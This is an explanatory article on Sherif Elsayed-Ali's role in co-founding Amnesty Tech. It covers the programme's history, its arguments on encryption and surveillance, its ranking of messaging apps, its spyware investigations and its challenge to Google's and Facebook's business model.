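# Sherif Elsayed-Ali and the Founding of Amnesty Tech

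## How was Amnesty Tech founded, and what was Elsayed-Ali's part in it?

Sherif Elsayed-Ali and Tanya O'Carroll co-founded Amnesty Tech, Amnesty International's programme on technology and human rights. Elsayed-Ali led the programme until he left Amnesty sometime between July 2018 and July 2019. Its staff investigate spyware, censorship, governments' use of artificial intelligence and the conduct of large technology companies.

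Amnesty's central body, the International Secretariat, runs global research and policy, and its national sections campaign in their own countries. Members elect an International Board, which picks the Secretary General to head the Secretariat, as Amnesty explains in its overview of its leadership. The movement is funded largely by subscriptions and donations and keeps itself independent of governments, according to the UN refugee agency's profile, *Amnesty International*.

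Most of its research starts with specific people whose rights have been violated. "It always goes back to the people affected," Elsayed-Ali told Neill and Gibbons (2018) in *Humanity in the Machine Age*, an interview for the research company Dscout. He added that Amnesty tries to avoid abstract or theoretical terms. His own early work took this approach. In *Palestinian refugees in Lebanon*, Elsayed-Ali (2006) described families of up to ten people sharing one room, and a woman whom police held until someone pulled down the brick wall her husband had built. He then compared these cases with the treaties Lebanon had ratified.

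He was then the Secretariat's refugee officer for the Middle East and North Africa. He had grown up in Egypt, studied engineering and international law at the American University in Cairo, and later took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard. The Org's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, a business directory entry, dates his civil engineering studies to 1995–2000 and his time at Harvard to 2009–2010. He rose to head of refugee and migrants' rights and still held that post in early 2015, when, in *Opening Our Hearts to Syria's Refugee Crisis* (Elsayed-Ali, 2015), he pressed rich countries to resettle Syrians.

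Amnesty has traditionally focused its research on governments, which, unlike companies, sign human rights treaties. The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people against abuses by businesses, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims must be able to get a remedy. To meet their responsibility, companies must carry out human rights due diligence, which is ongoing work to find, prevent and account for the harm they may do. The principles are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly, but they hold companies responsible even where national law requires less. Amnesty later based much of its argument about technology companies on this responsibility.

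### The Panic Button

The fullest account of the founding is *The Journey of Amnesty Tech* by Sara Baker of The Engine Room, a non-profit that helps civil society groups use technology and data. It draws on internal programme documents and on interviews from June and July 2020. It is a friendly account. Amnesty supported the research, seven of the eight interviewees spoke as Amnesty people, and one of them, Danna Ingleton, also advised the project while she was the programme's deputy director. The Engine Room had also been a partner in the team's first project. The interviewees were recalling events up to nine years old, so documents from the time are a useful check, particularly for dates and money.

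Baker's account begins with the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 and 2012, when protesters used social media to spread the word and people at Amnesty began to discuss how technology was changing activism. In 2012 Amnesty hired O'Carroll as project officer for technology and human rights, its first role on the subject. The Ford Foundation had given Amnesty $125,000 to explore more direct uses of technology. In a later post on the lessons of those years, O'Carroll, Ingleton and Matsushita recall that this money paid for a part-time position, a public design competition and the first version of an app.

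The app, Panic Button, was for human rights defenders, such as activists, lawyers and journalists who work to protect the rights of others. Amnesty had asked the public for ideas on how technology could help prevent unlawful detention, and about 350 designers and developers helped design the app. When a defender in danger quickly pressed an Android phone's power button several times, the app sent a prepared message with the phone's location to up to three chosen contacts, according to The Independent's article at the launch, *Amnesty launches 'Panic Button' app to help activists and journalists in emergencies*. O'Carroll reasoned that a detained person's network can do most in the first hours after the arrest.

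Amnesty piloted the app in 2014 with 120 defenders from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Trainers also taught a planning method called PACT ("Prepare to Act"), in which defenders agreed beforehand with their contacts on what each would do after an alert. Amnesty's own evaluation of the pilot relied mainly on reports from 39 participants, so the favourable testimony comes from about a third of the group.

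Amnesty gave up the app in September 2017. *Panic Button*, by O'Carroll, Ingleton and Matsushita, gives three reasons: Amnesty had received no substantial outside funding for the app since a £100,000 award from Google in June 2013, it could not fix the problem of false alarms, and it had too few staff to keep in touch with users.

The false alarms came from how the app detected its trigger, not from a programming error. Defenders had asked for a trigger that worked without opening the app, and the developers chose five fast presses of the power button. On Android, an app could detect these presses only by the screen turning on and off. A burst of text messages also turns the screen on and off, and many users received such bursts whenever they bought phone credit, because mobile operators sent several promotions at once. The phone then registered five presses and alerted the user's contacts.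 A more complicated trigger would have reduced the false alarms, but feedback from activists in Nairobi who tried some alternatives persuaded the developers that it would make the app too hard to use in an emergency.

More funding might have given the team more time, but the Open Technology Fund, one of the few bodies that supported such tools for years, received its budget from the US State Department, and Amnesty does not accept government funds. The team kept the PACT training and began asking Google and Apple to build emergency alerts into every phone.

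The app failed as a product but was useful inside Amnesty. O'Carroll told Baker that it was a "shiny thing that people could understand" and led to wider conversations about how technology affected research and the safety of activists. It also gave her a reason to present to senior leaders in person.

### From one post to a programme

Those leaders took the subject more seriously after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on mass surveillance in 2013. Baker's interviewees remembered the leaks convincing senior management that Amnesty needed a dedicated team.

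Creating the team still took negotiation, which Elsayed-Ali called "years of hustling". Alix Dunn, an informal adviser from outside Amnesty, described O'Carroll as "the main fire" behind the effort. Elsayed-Ali contributed his seniority. He had been at Amnesty longer, and he said he had "a lot of capital in the organisation" and could push proposals through. Baker concludes that the two of them could pitch a team at all only because of his credibility. Ingleton came to the subject from the physical protection of defenders, where she kept encountering digital threats. Milena Marin, of Amnesty's crisis programme, argued for small experiments that would improve research in different departments. Privacy International, a campaigning group in London, supplied contacts and advice on where Amnesty could be most useful.

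The advocates made the proposal easier to accept by promising that it would be "budget neutral", meaning that they would use existing resources until outside money arrived. After they had lobbied for about a year and a half, Amnesty committed 1.5 posts, with O'Carroll working full-time and Elsayed-Ali spending half his time as her manager. A year later, it created a full-time management post and added a researcher, which made a team of three.

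Baker writes that the initial funding came from Amnesty's German section, whose Secretary General, Markus N. Beeko, paid for three positions. This can be true only of the team's funding, since a 2012 grant from Ford had already supported O'Carroll's first post. Ford later provided more funding. O'Carroll, who knew the digital rights field well, proposed to the foundation that Amnesty hire technologists who came from, or knew, the regions where they would work.

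O'Carroll had seen what one technologist could do. In October 2014 she advertised in *Spotlight on Amnesty International* for a fellow under a scheme run by Ford and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She wrote that Amnesty had to understand "the mechanics of the Internet itself" to challenge censorship and unlawful surveillance. Mozilla (2015) announced the following June that Tim Sammut, a network security engineer, would spend ten months at Amnesty. According to MozillaWiki, he was to work on tools and policies to protect human rights workers from targeted attacks online. O'Carroll called the experience "a real gamechanger". The fellow gave researchers a new vocabulary and was good at talking to management.

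Baker also describes a hacker in Berlin, who held one of the posts the German section funded, as the first technologist. The most likely explanation is that Sammut was the first to work with the team, as a visiting fellow, and the hacker was the first Amnesty hired. Until 2016, Amnesty had tried to give basic digital security training to as many defenders as it could. That year, according to a companion study by The Engine Room (2022), the team started to plan for technologists in several regions, who would support a small number of organisations over a long period.

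By 2018 the team had enough outside funding to launch a larger research programme. Two years later the programme was one of the Secretariat's two flagship research programmes, with separate teams for surveillance, artificial intelligence and big data, and the technical investigation of attacks.

### Which year, and whose programme?

The founding therefore has three plausible dates. Amnesty created its first technology post in 2012. Neill and Gibbons, who interviewed Elsayed-Ali, write that he founded the "technology and human rights program" in 2015, after leading the refugee work. Amnesty launched the large research programme in 2018.

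The middle date fits his career best. In February 2015 he was still described in print as head of refugee and migrants' rights. He was deputy director of global issues by 2 July, when he responded in The Intercept to a British tribunal's admission that the government had spied on Amnesty (Elsayed-Ali, 2015). Baker doesn't say when the year and a half of lobbying began. If it began with the Snowden leaks of June 2013, the first 1.5 posts date from around the start of 2015, which agrees with his version. If it began with O'Carroll's arrival in 2012, they date from between mid-2013 and mid-2014. The work therefore started in 2012, and the team between mid-2013 and early 2015.

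The name "Amnesty Tech" came later. In July 2018 Neill and Gibbons still used the longer title, and they gave Elsayed-Ali's post as Director of Global Issues and Research. He had left by 12 July 2019, when the description of a podcast episode, Humanity, Wired's *AI for Good* (2019), introduced him as a director at Element AI, a Canadian artificial intelligence company. Profiles from his time there already call his former programme "Amnesty Tech". OpenGlobalRights' *Sherif Elsayed-Ali* lists him as a former director of both "Global Thematic Issues and Amnesty Tech", which suggests that the name came into use before he left, probably in the second half of 2018 or early 2019. However, his biographers may have applied the new name to his old job.

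The sources also disagree about whether he founded Amnesty Tech or co-founded it. RightsCon's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, a speaker biography for a digital rights conference, says he "founded" it. CogX's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, an almost identical biography for a technology festival, says "co-founded". He also uses "co-founded" himself in the World Economic Forum's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, a first-person profile. The Skoll Foundation, which funds social entrepreneurs, describes O'Carroll as a co-founder of the programme too.

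Elsayed-Ali is accurately described as a co-founder. O'Carroll held the first post, ran the first project, brought in Ford and kept pressing for a team. Elsayed-Ali understood the subject early, gave it half his time as a manager and used his standing to win approval from people who could have refused it. Either contribution would probably have failed without the other. Elsayed-Ali also held wider jobs from 2015 onwards, so technology was only ever one part of his responsibilities at Amnesty.

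### From "a medium at best" to a subject of research

The founders wanted to change how Amnesty thought about technology. In the early years most colleagues regarded it as a means of communication, or in Elsayed-Ali's phrase "a medium at best". On that view, a human rights organisation only needs to work out which tools help campaigners reach people and how to keep those tools safe. Elsayed-Ali, O'Carroll and Ingleton held that technology had to be examined "for what it means for human rights in and of itself". A researcher who accepts this asks whether a surveillance system violates the right to privacy, who built it and who is answerable for it, and then collects evidence as for any other abuse.

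Panic Button reflected the older view because it used a phone to help with arrest, a familiar problem. The newer view was already present in O'Carroll's 2014 advertisement, which described the technical and legal "tools of control" in governments' hands and announced campaigns for 2015 against unlawful digital surveillance.

Elsayed-Ali argued for the change on the grounds that technology is one of the large forces that alter both the risks to people's rights and the means of protecting them. He told Baker that an organisation that leaves such forces out of its analysis is "just not keeping up". A sceptical colleague could have answered that Amnesty should put prisoners and refugees first. The harm from surveillance is also harder to show than the harm from torture, because victims often do not know they are being watched and may have no injury to photograph.

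O'Carroll found that many Amnesty researchers, and the teams working on particular countries, saw surveillance as "a hazard of doing human rights work", something to guard against and put up with, rather than as a violation. She wanted them to document and respond to it as they would an unlawful detention. According to Ingleton, those who carried out the first investigations had to present technology as a human rights issue, invent a method and defend it to colleagues, all at the same time. O'Carroll believed the reports had begun to change attitudes, but in 2020 she still called this a challenge across the human rights field.

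Amnesty's size and habits also created obstacles. Staff described slow approvals, uncertainty over whose agreement they needed, and long waits even for laptops. The team also made the mistake of hiring before it had worked out what kind of person it needed, and some early hires took so long to settle in that projects fell behind. Ramy Raoof, one of the technologists, said that Amnesty "was not prepared to hire and manage technologists in that model". The team then looked for technologists who understood human rights and could tolerate bureaucracy. For each one, it tried to hire a researcher, lawyer or advocate with a more traditional background who could explain the work to the rest of the organisation.

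Amnesty's geographic imbalance was harder to fix. Its leadership was largely in the global North, while many of the people it served lived in the South, and some interviewees thought its ways of working took little account of conditions there. Some also worried that an organisation with Amnesty's money and reputation would push smaller groups out of the field. Baker reports this concern and remarks that the same power had made the programme possible, which is true but doesn't address the concern.

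### After Amnesty

At Element AI, Elsayed-Ali was first director of partnerships and then set up the company's climate work. In 2020 he co-founded Carbon Re, which uses artificial intelligence to cut fuel use and emissions in heavy industries such as cement. He was still its chief executive when Business Chief (2023) quoted him that October. He appears to have since returned to technology policy. Another entry in The Org, a directory, lists him as the current executive director of the Future of Technology Institute but also as "Senior Fellow", so his exact position there is uncertain.

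The programme has kept growing since he left. It had three people in its first years and 15, in seven countries, by mid-2020, when O'Carroll was its director. The ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija*, an undated biography of a later interim director, gives the most recent figure, a staff of 30.

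## What did he and his team argue about surveillance and encryption?

In a January 2016 interview, Elsayed-Ali called the choice between security and human rights a false dichotomy. He considered Snowden a champion of human rights. He accepted that some security work needs secrecy but insisted that even this work be accountable. He also said that technology companies have a duty to ask how others could misuse their products.

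Amnesty held that a state may lawfully intercept someone's communications if it has reasonable suspicion, a basis in law and a legitimate aim such as fighting serious crime, and if the interception is strictly necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Mass surveillance, which collects the data of whole populations without individual suspicion, always fails this test. Encryption was a harder question because it can also block surveillance that Amnesty considers lawful.

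### The case for encryption

Amnesty International's *Encryption*, published on 22 March 2016, set out the organisation's first official position on the subject. Encryption scrambles data so that only its owner or the intended recipient can read it. Amnesty argued that encryption supports freedom of expression and assembly as well as privacy, because people who can keep their messages private can share opinions, look for information and organise without fear of reprisals. A government that restricts encryption may therefore interfere with those rights, and must show that the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

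Amnesty concluded that a "backdoor" can never meet this standard. A backdoor is a technical measure that weakens encryption so that someone other than the sender and recipient, usually the authorities, can access the data. Amnesty called this "inherently disproportionate" because it exposes everyone who uses the product in order to reach a few suspects.

Proportionality normally means weighing each case, so a blanket conclusion needs strong support. Amnesty relied on the technical claim that nobody can build a backdoor that only the right authorities can use. Later that year it summarised security experts' reasons: access systems add flaws by making software more complex, whoever holds the key becomes a target for hackers, and nobody has worked out how such a system would operate across many countries' laws. If engineers solved these problems, Amnesty would have to weigh the benefit to the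 police against the remaining harm to users.

The paper came out while the FBI was trying to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, shooting. In its press release, Amnesty International accepted that the FBI might have a legitimate reason to see the phone's data, but objected to requiring Apple to write software to defeat its own security features. Elsayed-Ali warned that other governments would then make similar demands of hundreds of smaller companies. He compared banning encryption to "banning envelopes and curtains".

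### Ranking the messaging apps

In October 2016 the technology and human rights team applied the argument to companies. Amnesty International's *For Your Eyes Only?* (2016) ranked 11 companies that ran the world's most popular messaging services. Amnesty based five criteria on the due diligence expected of companies under the UN Guiding Principles. It scored each company from 0 (not met at all) to 3 (completely met) on each criterion, then converted the total to a score out of 100.

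| Company | Recognises risks to users | End-to-end encryption by default | Informs users | Discloses government requests | Publishes technical details | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Messenger, WhatsApp) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 73 |
| Apple | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 67 |
| Telegram | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 53 |
| Line | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 47 |
| Viber | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 47 |
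| Kakao | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Microsoft (Skype) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Snapchat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 26 |
| Blackberry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Tencent (QQ, WeChat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Snapchat's 4 points out of 15 equal 26.7 out of 100, which Amnesty printed as 26, although it rounded Apple's 66.7 up to 67. The slip doesn't change the ranking. Amnesty wrote to all 11 companies and used their answers along with public information. Eight replied, and Blackberry, Google and Tencent did not.

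All the apps had at least transport encryption, which protects a message on its way to the company's servers but lets the company read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient hold the keys. Amnesty called this the minimum for a messaging service and wanted it on by default, since most people never turn on an optional setting. Only Apple, Line and Viber had turned on end-to-end encryption by default in all their messaging apps.

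But end-to-end encryption by default counted for only a fifth of the score. Line and Viber got full marks for it and still finished below Telegram, which offered it only as an option, and Google, which had it on one app out of three. Facebook came first even though Messenger did not encrypt end to end by default. Three of Snapchat's four points came from its openness about government requests and its refusal to build backdoors. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how a company behaved than to how well its app protected messages.

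Amnesty acknowledged other limits of its ranking. It did not test how well each company had built its encryption, or whether an app had other weaknesses. Apple received full marks for encryption although researchers at Johns Hopkins University had found "significant vulnerabilities" in iMessage, which Apple had since taken steps to fix. Encryption also generally does not hide metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where. Amnesty left out Signal, whose encryption many experts considered the best available, because the app had relatively few users. Amnesty International Ireland (2016) told editors not to treat the ranking as an endorsement of any app for people at risk.

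Microsoft complained that the ranking did not reflect Skype's "comprehensive work" on privacy and security, including its legal challenges, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft comments on Amnesty Int'l report on digital security of messaging apps* (2016). Amnesty had not tried to measure all of that work, and Microsoft did not dispute that Skype lacked end-to-end encryption.

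The publicity gives little evidence of Elsayed-Ali's own views. Amnesty's international press release, *Snapchat, Skype among apps not protecting users' privacy* (2016), quotes him several times, but the Irish version attributes the same words to Colm O'Gorman, the Irish section's director. Elsayed-Ali spoke for himself to the broadcaster Euronews, whose *Snapchat, Skype, Blackberry get low marks on privacy protection in Amnesty report* (2016) quotes him calling privacy "a fundamental part of human rights".

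### His essay and the police objection

Elsayed-Ali made his own argument at greater length the following month in the openDemocracy essay *Right to privacy requires encrypted messaging*. He imagined the year 2036, when a trillion connected sensors record everything from people's vital signs to the movement of goods, and privacy no longer exists unless designers have made it a core principle. Messaging mattered to him because it was the most private form of digital communication that billions of people had.

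He compared encryption to the lock on a house. Nobody deliberately makes flawed locks or gives the local police a master key, he argued, even though criminals can use locks too. He said stronger encryption is harder to open, "and it should be".

He also argued that a ban on end-to-end encryption would take protection away from billions of ordinary users, while even moderately sophisticated criminals would switch to another tool. The technology is free, widely available and fairly easy to copy. He repeated this argument in March 2017, saying "You cannot uninvent end-to-end encryption" in Amnesty International's *EU* (2017), when European governments were discussing police access to apps such as WhatsApp.

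His third argument was that private conversation is valuable because ideas that change the world often begin as "crazy exchanges" between a few people. He asked whether people who could not trust in privacy would still believe in a flat earth and bow to divine kings.

Police and security agencies call their problem "going dark". Even if a judge has approved a warrant against a named suspect on good evidence, with all the legal safeguards that Amnesty asks for, a company cannot hand over messages when it has designed its service so that it can't read them. A house lock is different, because officers with a warrant can force the door. States also have a duty to protect people from crime, which Amnesty accepts. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in 2016 that terrorists were increasingly using end-to-end encrypted apps, and that encryption of messages in transit overwhelmingly affected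 national security cases. In Brazil, judges ordered three temporary shutdowns of WhatsApp in disputes over data that it could not supply.

Elsayed-Ali's reply answers only part of this objection. The lock and the envelope are good analogies for strong security, but the state can open both with a warrant. He wrote that until recently nobody had claimed that all communications should be accessible, and that a private conversation stayed private unless someone talked or spied. That is largely true of two people talking in a room, but a text message is more like a letter or a phone call, and states have long opened letters and tapped telephones.

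His point about criminals is right for organised groups but weaker for other offenders, many of whom are not even moderately sophisticated and use whatever is on their phone. Amnesty wanted encryption by default because most people don't change their settings. For the same reason, careless criminals' messages would be readable if companies dropped the default. A restriction would therefore catch some people, but it would make every other user less secure.

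The strongest argument is the one about general security. If thieves and hostile governments can also use a weakness built for the police, a warrant requirement does not protect anyone from them. Police would also still have other sources of evidence, such as metadata and the suspect's own phone. In 2017 Elsayed-Ali called protecting the public "absolutely essential" and said that the authorities already had an array of surveillance and counter-terrorism powers. He did not estimate how many investigations fail because police cannot read messages, a figure needed to judge whether those powers are enough.

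The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026. Early in 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted cloud data, which can include messages saved in phone backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest cloud encryption option from British users. Amnesty International UK and Human Rights Watch opposed the order, citing UN resolutions that call on governments not to interfere with encryption. Amnesty International again asked for strong protection for encryption, and cited its 2016 paper, in *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights*, its evidence for the UN Human Rights Council's 62nd session.

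### From training defenders to investigating attacks

End-to-end encryption protects a message only while it travels between two phones. Spyware takes over one of the phones, where the messages are readable, so a government that uses it needs no backdoor. The team worked on both this targeted surveillance and mass surveillance from the start. Baker recounts that when the team moved from training many defenders to supporting a few organisations, it learned that it could contribute most by researching the attacks. Defenders usually wanted to know whether they and their phones were safe, and the technologists had no simple answer.

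In June 2018, while Elsayed-Ali was still at Amnesty, someone targeted one of its employees and a Saudi activist with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Amnesty International's *Moroccan human rights defenders targeted using malicious NSO Israeli spyware* describes the use of the same spyware against two people in Morocco. Each received text messages with a link that, if clicked, would have secretly installed Pegasus and given the sender almost complete control of the phone. Because NSO was known to sell only to government agencies, Amnesty suspected the Moroccan security services, which was a reasonable inference but did not identify the agency responsible. Amnesty published these findings in October 2019, after Elsayed-Ali had left, and Ingleton spoke for the programme.

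Amnesty also supported a lawsuit in Israel to revoke NSO's export licence, but a Tel Aviv court rejected it in July 2020 for lack of evidence. Such evidence is hard to get because the trade is secretive. When Amnesty reported another attack in Morocco, NSO said that "state confidentiality concerns" prevented it from confirming or denying that the country was a customer, according to *Morocco Hacked Journalist's Phone*, an article by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. NSO said it licensed its technology to states to fight terrorism and serious crime, and that it would review the allegations and investigate if warranted. WhatsApp had more success in its own case, and in May 2025 Amnesty welcomed a ruling against NSO as a "momentous win".

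Amnesty now wants states to ban "highly invasive" spyware. It defines this as spyware that has unlimited access to a device by default and cannot be restricted to what a particular case requires, or whose use nobody can independently audit. It includes Pegasus and Intellexa's Predator in this category. It wants a moratorium on all other spyware until safeguards can prevent abuse. This makes the police objection harder to answer, because hacking a suspect's phone is one of the main ways to read encrypted messages without a backdoor, and Amnesty would prevent much of that hacking too.

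### Recent findings of the Security Lab

Amnesty's Security Lab, a team of digital security and forensics specialists, has continued to find attacks. In December 2025 it helped media organisations verify leaked files from Intellexa. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that the files contained further technical evidence that Predator was used in known cases of abuse in Greece and Egypt. The same investigation covered a human rights lawyer in Pakistan who received a suspicious WhatsApp link that summer. The lab identified the link as an attempted Predator attack. A Pakistani intelligence officer told the newspaper Dawn that there was "not an iota of truth" in the report (*Pakistan denies claims of use of Israeli spyware*).

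In February 2026, Amnesty International USA's *Angola* (2026) announced the first forensic confirmation of Predator spyware in Angola, in a 2024 attack on the journalist Teixeira Cândido. The lab had "high confidence" that the links used in the attack belonged to Predator and found that Cândido's phone had been infected at least once, according to Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026). In Serbia, the SHARE Foundation found that a wave of spyware attacks on student activists and others had targeted 14 people. Amnesty confirmed a new version of NoviSpy, another spyware program, on two devices, and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab confirmed a Pegasus infection "with high probability", CyberScoop (2026) reported.

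The lab published another report on Morocco on 1 October 2026. Amnesty International Österreich's *Marokko* summarises the report, in which Amnesty names the domestic intelligence service, the DGST, as the agency that used Pegasus against activists and journalists between 2017 and 2021. A former DGST employee, under the pseudonym Safir, told Amnesty over several years of interviews that agents secretly filmed people in offices, cars and bedrooms, and got phone shops to sell devices that already carried spyware. Amnesty says it confirmed his central claims through independent sources, technical evidence and interviews with defenders. *Un informe de Amnistía Internacional atribuye a Marruecos el espionaje con Pegasus* (Anido, 2026) reports that Amnesty also found that the Pegasus accounts it attributes to Morocco had infected the phones of two Spanish ministers, Margarita Robles and Fernando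 Grande-Marlaska.

Morocco has previously denied using spyware against its citizens, according to allAfrica's *Morocco Accused of Using Spyware Against Activists, Journalists* (2026). It also sued several media organisations for defamation over earlier Pegasus reports, but French and German courts rejected or dismissed the cases, according to OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says*. Outsiders cannot question Safir, an anonymous witness, but Safir's account and the leaked data provide evidence of which agency was responsible, which Amnesty lacked in 2019. The report is much weaker evidence that the DGST still uses Pegasus, because the Pegasus cases it attributes to the agency end in 2021.

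## How did the programme come to challenge the business model of large technology companies?

When the technology and human rights team ranked messaging companies in 2016, it assumed that a low-scoring company could treat its users better and keep making money the same way. By November 2019, Amnesty held that Google and Facebook could not respect privacy while they made their money from personal data. Elsayed-Ali was at Amnesty when this change began but left before Amnesty set out the full argument.

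### Counting abuse on Twitter

In March 2018, while Elsayed-Ali was still at Amnesty, the organisation published *Toxic Twitter*, a report on violence and abuse against women on the platform. Amnesty concluded that Twitter did not adequately investigate reports of abuse or explain its responses, and that many women censored themselves as a result. Amnesty was still asking for better conduct, and one of its main demands was that Twitter publish meaningful figures on the reports it received and how it responded to them.

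Twitter did not provide the figures Amnesty wanted, so Amnesty made its own estimate with Element AI, the company Elsayed-Ali later joined. *Troll Patrol*, released in December 2018, covers 14.5 million tweets from 2017 that mentioned any of 778 women. The women were politicians in the British Parliament and the US Congress, and journalists at outlets ranging from Breitbart to the Guardian. More than 6,500 volunteers labelled 288,000 of the tweets as abusive, problematic or neither. Several people judged each tweet, and three specialists labelled a sample of 1,000 as a check. Element AI then extrapolated from the labels to all 14.5 million tweets.

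Amnesty estimated that 7.1% of the tweets were abusive or problematic, about 1.1 million over the year. The 324 politicians received some 867,000 of them, or nearly 2,700 each, while the 454 journalists received about 500 each. The rates also differed by ethnic background:

| Women | Problematic | Abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Latina | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Asian | 5.7% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
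| Mixed-race | 5.8% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |

Amnesty's summary states that Black women were 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in "abusive or problematic" tweets, but its own percentages support that figure only for abusive tweets. For those, 2.2 divided by 1.2 is 1.83, a gap of about 83%, and the extra point probably comes from rounding. The gap is about 60% for problematic tweets and 63% for both kinds together. Later in the same text, Amnesty applies the 84% figure to abusive tweets alone. Amnesty also found that women of colour as a group were 34% more likely to be targeted than white women, but Black women account for nearly all of that difference. Latina women were less likely overall to be targeted than white women, although they were 81% more likely to receive physical threats.

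Amnesty classed tweets as "abusive" if they broke Twitter's own rules, for example with threats or racist or sexist slurs. "Problematic" tweets were hurtful or hostile but did not necessarily break those rules. One of Amnesty's examples told a woman to be good and go and wash the dishes. Twitter objected to the "problematic" category. Vijaya Gadde, who led its legal and safety policy, said it was unclear how Amnesty had defined such content and whether it wanted Twitter to remove it.

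Amnesty defines problematic tweets and accepts that they may be legitimate speech that Twitter need not delete. It counted them because hostile messages can silence people who receive many of them. That is a good reason to measure them, but only about one tweet in 80 was abusive, so the 7.1% figure makes rule-breaking look more than five times as common as it was. On the other hand, Amnesty collected the tweets in March 2018 and could not count any that Twitter or their authors had already deleted.

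Element AI also trained a model to detect abuse automatically. For every 14 tweets, the model flagged two and the specialists flagged one, so at least half of the model's flags were wrong by the specialists' standard. Amnesty concluded that such software could assist trained moderators but should not replace them.

On 12 December 2018 Twitter began publishing figures on how it enforced its rules, as Amnesty had asked. Users had reported 2.8 million accounts for abuse, and Twitter had acted against 248,000 of them, about 9%. Amnesty called the publication encouraging but still wanted figures for individual tweets, response times and the number of moderators working in each language.

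Elsayed-Ali moved from Amnesty to Element AI between July 2018 and July 2019, so he may still have been at Amnesty when the Twitter results came out, or he may already have left. In his 2018 interview with Neill and Gibbons, he discussed automated decisions and how technology might change the human species, but not how technology companies make money.

### Dragonfly

In the same period, Amnesty campaigned for Google to drop Dragonfly, a planned search engine for China that would have censored its results to satisfy the government. According to Baker, Amnesty coordinated closely with Google employees who opposed the project. Baker does not say who these employees were, what they and Amnesty did together, or who at Amnesty led the campaign.

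On 17 December 2018 Amnesty welcomed reports that Google had ended the project. In July 2019 it was still pressing the company to promise never to censor search in China. Amnesty later wrote that protests by employees and human rights groups had forced Google to stop. Amnesty was describing the success of its own campaign, and its account does not separate the effect of outside pressure from that of the employees, who could also refuse to do the work.

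Amnesty first treated Dragonfly mainly as a case of censorship. A year later it used the project as an example of Google's drive to collect data, since a return to China would have given the company access to more than 800 million internet users. In leaked remarks, Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, had described Dragonfly as part of an initiative to reach the "Next Billion Users". The remarks show that Google wanted more users but not that data was the main reason, although the two aims are hard to separate in a company that depends on targeted advertising.

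### The argument of *Surveillance Giants*

Amnesty made its full case against the companies' business model in November 2019, at least four months after Elsayed-Ali had left. *Tanya O'Carroll, Senior Fellow*, a biography from Foxglove, the legal campaign group she later joined, credits O'Carroll with leading Amnesty Tech's challenge to that model.

Amnesty International's *Surveillance Giants* (2019) describes how Google and Facebook earn money through what Amnesty called the "surveillance-based business model". The companies offer useful services and collect data about the people who use them, and about many who don't. Their software sorts people into groups and predicts their interests and behaviour. The companies charge advertisers to reach a chosen group, without selling the data. Advertising made up 84% of Google's revenue and 98% of Facebook's.

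Amnesty's argument starts from the dominance of Google and Facebook. Google handled over 90% of internet searches, and its Android system ran on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Facebook's main platform had 2.45 billion monthly users, and its two messaging apps held 75% of the mobile messaging market outside China. Amnesty concluded that most people cannot take part in modern life without these companies. A person can switch to another search engine in a minute, so market share alone doesn't prove this. Leaving a social network is harder, because friends and relatives stay behind. Avoiding the companies' tracking is harder still. In 2018 Facebook's "Like" button was on 8.4 million websites, and Facebook received information about visitors to those sites, including people without a Facebook account.

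People give these services personal data instead of money. Amnesty argued that they do not freely agree to this exchange. European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, but someone who refuses to let Facebook use their data for advertising loses access to Facebook. If they also cannot reasonably do without the service, they have no real choice.

Amnesty supported this point with the companies' history. Facebook promised in its first privacy policy not to use cookies to collect private information from any user, and Google said in its early policy that it told advertisers about its users only in aggregate. Facebook began using people's web browsing to target advertisements in 2014. In 2016 Google allowed itself to combine data from its advertising network with personal data from its other services. In Amnesty's view, users would have gone elsewhere if the companies had tried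 this while they still had strong competitors. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that many users didn't notice the changes or didn't mind them enough to leave.

Amnesty's most ambitious claim is that the business model conflicts with the right to privacy itself. Amnesty divides this right into freedom from intrusion, control over information about oneself, and space to form and express an identity, and says constant tracking and profiling damage all three. It then applies the test it used against government mass surveillance. When a company collects data on billions of people, nobody can judge whether surveillance of each person is necessary and proportionate, so Amnesty concludes that corporate surveillance on this scale can never be permissible.

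This comparison can be challenged because companies cannot arrest people on the basis of what they learn, as governments can, and because human rights treaties bind states rather than companies. Amnesty answered with a 1988 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, which says that states must protect the right to privacy against interference by private bodies as well as by the state. The comment gives governments a duty to regulate companies, but companies' own responsibility rests on the non-binding UN Guiding Principles. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for new laws than as proof that Google and Facebook had broken existing ones.

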